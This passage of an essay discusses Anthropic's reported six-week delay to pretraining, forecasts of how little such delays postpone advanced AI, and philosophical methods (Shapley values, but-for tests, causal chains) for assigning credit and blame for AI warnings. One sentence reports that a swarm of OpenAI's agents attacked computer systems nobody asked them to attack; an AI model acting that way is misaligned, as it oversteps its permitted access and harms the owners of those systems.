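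Governments paid more attention. In July leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, and in November Britain held an international summit on AI safety. The letter may have helped bring these about, though ChatGPT had already made politicians interested in AI. Neither the promises nor the summit required anyone to stop training.

Amodei now wants to slow AI down, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause "made little sense back then". The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about the dangers of later models by studying them. That is a reason to think the extra time would have been less useful, but it doesn't show how much time a pause would have gained.

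### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training as well as release. Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data, before developers train it to behave in particular ways. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment (roughly, how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He said no safety or security incident at the company had caused the delay.

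One reader suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the real delay was shorter than six weeks. But *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from the teams that make its models more capable. It probably would not have moved that many people just for appearances.

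It is also uncertain how much of this delay the older warnings caused. In September Amodei had given two recent reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. A company that had never worried about catastrophe might have reacted to the attacks too, though perhaps less strongly.

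Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated the delay's effect on the technology in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The group's model projects that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a company with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in six weeks, but AI in general might arrive at almost the same time.

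### How six weeks becomes two or three days

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for a laboratory that stops doing larger training runs and later resumes. If its progress continues at the old rate, a 42-day pause delays it by 42 days. If it can catch up with an underlying curve, the pause eventually causes no delay. AI Impacts expected the truth to be somewhere in between. Lifland's estimate of a two to three day delay is 5 to 7 per cent of the 42 days, which is close to catching up completely.

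The estimate is so low mainly because research continues. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay applies to pretraining, not all of Anthropic's research and development. The company can still run experiments, improve its methods and train its existing models further.

Better methods recover some of the lost time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that methods improve by a factor of about 3.5 a year, meaning that the same computing power goes 3.5 times as far. In six weeks, the improvement is:

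*3.5^(6/52) ≈ 1.16*

A training run that would have taken 90 days if started in November would then take about 78 days if started in January, provided researchers could use all the new methods in it. The model would be finished 30 days late instead of 42.

If dangerous capabilities come from a model after the delayed one, the delay matters only as much as it slows the research in between. Researchers use each new model to help build the next, so a delay leaves them using the old one for longer. If that makes them 6 per cent slower for six weeks, they lose 6 per cent of 42 days, or about two and a half days. The 6 per cent is invented to match Lifland's answer, and the full calculation is much more complicated, but the example shows how delaying one model by six weeks can delay the research by only a few days.

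Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives a similar explanation for the proposal's effect, which is that researchers would keep working in the meantime with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

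| Measure | What it would postpone | Projected delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run, six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

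The superintelligence figures are Gould and Bostock's and the others are Lifland's. Both sets depend on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. A repeated 14-day wait has much more effect than a single six-week delay because each late model also delays the next one. Even so, 126 days is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain by slowing AI down.

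These projections depend on how much research continues during a delay. If the 100 people Anthropic moved were doing important work, progress will slow more than it would from the late pretraining run alone. A stricter pause would slow progress further. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for experiments or training. Even then, progress might not stop completely, since people could still find more efficient ways to run existing models.

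They also depend on how well improved methods can make up for a lack of computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* is more pessimistic about this. It measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and predicts that this length will grow half as fast if computing power does. By that reasoning, a lasting shortage of chips could delay AI by years. A single late training run would not necessarily do so, because a company can keep installing chips while it waits.

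### Does a laboratory's head start shrink in the same way?

Lifland estimates that a six-week delay at a leading company makes only two or three days' difference, and a six-week head start might make no more. At the same ratio, the one to three years that the three laboratories may have saved would shrink to about three to nine weeks. That might seem to excuse the people whose warnings helped to create the laboratories.

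But Anthropic postponed one training run and kept its researchers, its chips and most of its experiments. If nobody had founded OpenAI, the world would also have lacked many of the company's experiments, even if its researchers had found jobs elsewhere.

There was also much less competition in 2020. Even companies that could copy GPT-3 needed 11 months or more to produce anything comparable. In 2026 several companies are training similar models, so if one stopped altogether, another would probably reach the same point within months.

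AI did little AI research in 2020, so GPT-3 mattered more as proof that larger models were worth the money than as a tool for building its successor. Researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run is delayed for a few weeks, but managers who don't believe in scaling are much less likely to change their minds in that time.

Even now, the gap between companies may understate how much the leader contributes to AI progress. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's strategy leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. Conversely, the AI Futures Project expects that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would too, because they would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

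A six-week delay at OpenAI in early 2020 would probably have made GPT-3 about six weeks late, because nobody else was about to publish anything like it. The companies that started their own versions after reading about GPT-3 would probably have been about six weeks late as well.

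## How should credit be divided when several causes act together or in a chain?

Hiroshima and espionage probably both brought the first Soviet atomic bomb forward, but we can't just add up the time each one saved. A stolen design is most useful to a government that has already decided to hurry. When causes reinforce each other like this, the savings attributed to each under the but-for test can add up to more time than they saved together.

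Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb in 1957 without Hiroshima or any stolen designs. Hiroshima alone would have brought the test forward by six years, and the designs alone would not have brought it forward at all, because a small laboratory with hardly any uranium couldn't have used them. Together they brought it forward by eight years.

| What happened | First Soviet bomb | Time saved |
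|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1957 | None |
| Stolen designs only | 1957 | None |
| Hiroshima only | 1951 | 6 years |
| Both | 1949 | 8 years |

Without Hiroshima, the bomb would have come in 1957 instead of 1949, so Hiroshima's but-for effect is eight years. Without the designs, it would have come in 1951, so their but-for effect is two years. The two effects add up to ten years, although the bomb came only eight years early. The two years from 1949 to 1951 depended on both causes, so we have counted them twice.

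But-for effects can also add up to less than the total effect. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented at about the same time. This is another case of overdetermination. Each man would have invented calculus without the other, so both have a but-for effect of zero and neither gets any credit.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a total among several causes. We imagine adding the causes one at a time, in every possible order (two causes have only two orders), and note how much each one adds to the total. A cause's Shapley value is the average of the amounts it adds across all the orders.

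| Order | Hiroshima adds | Designs add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, then designs | 6 years | 2 years | 8 years |
| Designs, then Hiroshima | 8 years | 0 years | 8 years |
| Average | 7 years | 1 year | 8 years |

Hiroshima gets credit for seven years and the designs for one, for a total of eight. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) explains a shortcut for two causes. Each cause gets credit for what it would have achieved alone, and the two split the rest equally. Hiroshima would have achieved six years alone and the designs none, so each gets one of the two remaining years.

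Sempere argued for this method on the Effective Altruism Forum. The shares always add up to the total. Causes that play identical roles get identical shares, so Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit. A cause that would make no difference in any combination gets nothing. The Shapley value is the only formula that meets these three requirements and a fourth, that when separate problems are combined, each cause's share is the sum of its shares in those problems.

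In one of Sempere's examples, ten people each make and publish a copy of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI at first withheld, and the first copy does all the damage. None of them made a difference by the but-for test, since the other nine would have published anyway. The Shapley value assigns each person responsibility for a tenth of the damage.

Sempere also argues that the method leads to better decisions. In one example, two donors, Alice and Bob, have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that does 10. If both try to maximise their but-for effect, they choose the joint project, because each can claim all 15 units. If they try to maximise their Shapley values, they choose the separate projects, because 10 is more than half of 15, and together they do 20 units of good instead of 15.

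*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations in which people cooperate, but the American air force and the Soviet spies weren't deciding together how to spend a budget. For a historian, the method is useful mainly because it prevents double counting, but that doesn't make the figures of seven years and one year facts about the Soviet bomb in the way that a test date is.

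### Why the shares are hard to use

Calculating Shapley values requires knowing the result of every combination of causes. Two causes have four combinations and ten have 1,024, but we can observe only one. Sempere accepts that this is a weakness of the method. The usual estimates of the time that spies saved are for a country that already had a crash programme, and nobody has estimated what the stolen designs would have achieved without one. If the designs alone would have saved one year, their Shapley value would rise to a year and a half and Hiroshima's would fall to six and a half years.

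The shares also depend on which causes we list. Suppose that without a particular warning there would have been no American bomb, and therefore no Hiroshima and no designs to steal. Adding the warning to the list makes six possible orders. The warning and Hiroshima now get three years and eight months each, and the designs get eight months. Hiroshima's share falls by almost half only because we listed another cause.

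Adding the discoveries of fission and the neutron would shrink everyone's share further. Ozzie Gooen, who contributed several puzzles to Sempere's second essay, points out that if we include everyone who was necessary for a rescue, we have to include the rescuers' parents and grandparents. A Shapley value therefore means little without the list of causes used to calculate it.

The most practical objection is that someone deciding whether to act needs to know what difference the action will make. For a spy deciding in September 1945 whether to give Moscow the design, Hiroshima has already happened, so in our example handing it over will bring the Soviet bomb forward by two years. The Shapley value of one year would understate that effect by half.

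The philosopher Toby Ord made the same objection to Sempere's example of the donors. If Bob has already given $1,000 to the joint project, Alice can either complete it, which does 15 units of good, or fund a separate project that does 10. She should complete it, but a simple Shapley value calculation gives her more credit for the separate project. Ord suggests treating past decisions as fixed and averaging only over those still open. Sempere replies that this would encourage people to commit early to control what others do. This worry is reasonable for donors, who deal with each other repeatedly, but the spy can't change Hiroshima by refusing to take it into account.

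*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) also argues for counting the whole difference. If two people are both needed to save two lives, and each would have acted regardless of the other, each should count both lives. The argument comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who criticised the idea that people should count only an equal share of what they achieve together.

In one of Parfit's cases, four people must stand on a platform to save a hundred trapped miners. You could be one of them, or you could let a fifth person take your place and save ten other people by yourself. If you leave, everyone is saved, but if you stay, the ten die needlessly. Dividing credit equally favors staying, because your share of the miners would be 25 lives. The Shapley value favors leaving, because it takes the fifth person into account. With Sempere's inputs, it is 28 lives if you leave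 and 26 if you stay. It can still favor the wrong choice when the other people's decisions are already fixed, as it did for Alice.

### Does an effect pass along a chain?

Warnings from refugee physicists helped to start the work that led to the American bomb, and Hiroshima led Stalin to start a crash programme. Whether the warnings also sped up the Soviet bomb depends on whether Stalin would have started that programme later without them.

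Michael McDermott published a well-known counterexample in 1995 to the idea that whatever causes a cause also causes its effect. A man is about to set off a bomb by pressing a button with his right forefinger. A dog bites his right hand, so he presses the button with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press the button with his left hand, and pressing it caused the explosion. Yet it seems wrong to say that the dog caused the explosion, which would have happened without the bite.

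David Lewis was prepared to say that the bite caused the explosion. In *Causation as Influence* he argued that historians routinely trace a chain of causes and conclude that the first event caused the last. Without that inference they could say very little, because over long periods any claim about what would have happened otherwise becomes too speculative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the dispute hard to settle, partly because Lewis's theory relied on chains to explain preemption. But Lewis agreed that in cases like the bite, the first event "didn't matter" to the outcome. We can leave the dispute about the word "cause" open because both sides accept that the bite didn't make the bomb explode any sooner.

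The chain fails because its two links involve different comparisons. The bite made the man use his left hand instead of his right, while the explosion depended on his pressing the button instead of leaving it alone. Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* gives an exact condition for a but-for effect to pass through a middle event: without the first event, whatever took the middle event's place would have led to a different result. Without the bite, the man would have used his right hand and the bomb would still have exploded, so the bite's effect doesn't pass through to the explosion.

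For the Soviet bomb, the middle event is the American bomb of 1945. Suppose the warnings brought the American bomb forward by only a year. Without them, Stalin would have faced an American bomb in 1946, so the comparison should be with that world, not with one that had no American bomb, as people often assume. If he had then started his crash programme a year later, and his scientists and geologists had used some of the extra year to make progress, the Soviet bomb might have come eight months later (another invented figure). The warnings would then have sped it up by eight months, however much later it would have come with no American bomb at all.

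At each link in the chain, the change in timing from the previous link has to be big enough to affect the next event. If the Soviet Union would have been waiting for uranium anyway, for example, starting the crash programme a month later might not have changed the date of the test.

A change can also grow as it passes along a causal chain. If the American bomb had been three months late and Japan had surrendered first, Stalin might have waited for the public test of July 1946 before speeding up the Soviet bomb project. The three-month delay could then have postponed that speedup by most of a year.

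Halpern's condition requires us to assume throughout that the warnings never happened, because they might also have affected the Soviet bomb in other ways. For example, the MAUD report grew out of a warning and reached Moscow through a spy. If we suppose that the American bomb came later, we also have to suppose that the spies stole the design later, because they had to wait for American scientists to produce it. The worked example treated Hiroshima and the design as separate causes, but a warning that sped up the American project would have sped up both.

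The same test applies to the chain from Eliezer Yudkowsky to OpenAI. Suppose that without Yudkowsky's introduction to an investor, DeepMind's founders would have found the money six months later, and Google would still have bought the company in 2014. Elon Musk and Sam Altman would have had the same reason to start OpenAI in 2015, so the introduction would not have led to OpenAI starting any sooner. If DeepMind would never have found the money otherwise, the introduction might have mattered a great deal.

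### Contribution and blame

Hiroshima, spies, warnings and uranium may all have sped up the same bomb, but people often single out one as "the" cause. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote a classic book on causation in the law, noticed that the choice depends on who is asking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their example of a famine in India. A farmer might blame drought, while an international food agency might blame the government for not storing enough grain. Both could be right about what made a difference, but the agency is also judging what the government ought to have done.

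Causal credit can differ greatly from praise. In one of Gooen's puzzles, Emma notices 30 puppies drowning only because Mark is talking loudly on the phone beside them. She asks him to help, but he walks away, and she saves all 30 by herself. The rescue required both Mark's presence and Emma's effort, so each has a Shapley value of 15 puppies, although nobody would praise Mark.

Sempere acknowledges that Shapley values ignore people's intentions and what they could reasonably have expected. To decide whom to reward or punish, he suggests averaging the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each seemed beforehand. Suppose a scientist reasonably thinks a warning has a 10 per cent chance of speeding up a weapon by five years and a 90 per cent chance of doing nothing. The expected speedup is six months. If the unlikely outcome happens, the scientist has sped up the weapon by five years, but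 it would be fairer to judge the decision by the expected six months and the good the warning was likely to do.

Einstein and Szilard asked Roosevelt to support uranium research, so they could foresee that their letter might help produce an American bomb. In 1939 it would have been much harder to foresee that the United States would drop one on Japan and that Stalin would respond with a crash programme. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls foresaw a way their warning could backfire, and asked the British government to keep it secret.

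People who warned about AI in the 2010s had less excuse to be surprised, because Shane Legg had raised the possibility of an arms race in 2011. But someone who foresees that a warning might do harm can still be right to give it if staying silent seems more dangerous.

The builders also made their own choices. Musk and Altman could have responded to the danger by paying for safety research or campaigning for regulation instead of starting a laboratory. Even if somebody else would have built AGI anyway, that isn't enough to remove their responsibility. Lewis uses a story by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to explain why. A neuroscientist wants a man called Jones to behave in a certain way, and is ready to take control of his brain if he doesn't. Jones does what she wants without any interference, so he is responsible for what he did even though he could not have brought about a different result.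 Likewise, people who give warnings can't escape responsibility just by saying that others would have given the same ones.

Parfit went further and argued that an act can be wrong even if it makes no difference by itself. If two people shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal, neither is excused by saying that their own shot did no harm. Some philosophers dispute this principle, though it would still be odd to excuse each shooter because the other also fired. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) discusses Frank Jackson's argument that people who judge acts only by their consequences need not accept the principle.

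Blame also depends on what the person giving the warning asked for. Roosevelt did roughly what Einstein recommended, whereas someone who hears "nobody will be able to control this" and decides to build it has rejected the advice. The warning may have contributed just as much in both cases, but the person who gave it usually deserves less blame for the result if the builder rejected their advice. Any blame for helping a builder is separate from blame for giving a warning. Yudkowsky, for example, could have argued that AGI was dangerous without introducing DeepMind's founders to an investor.
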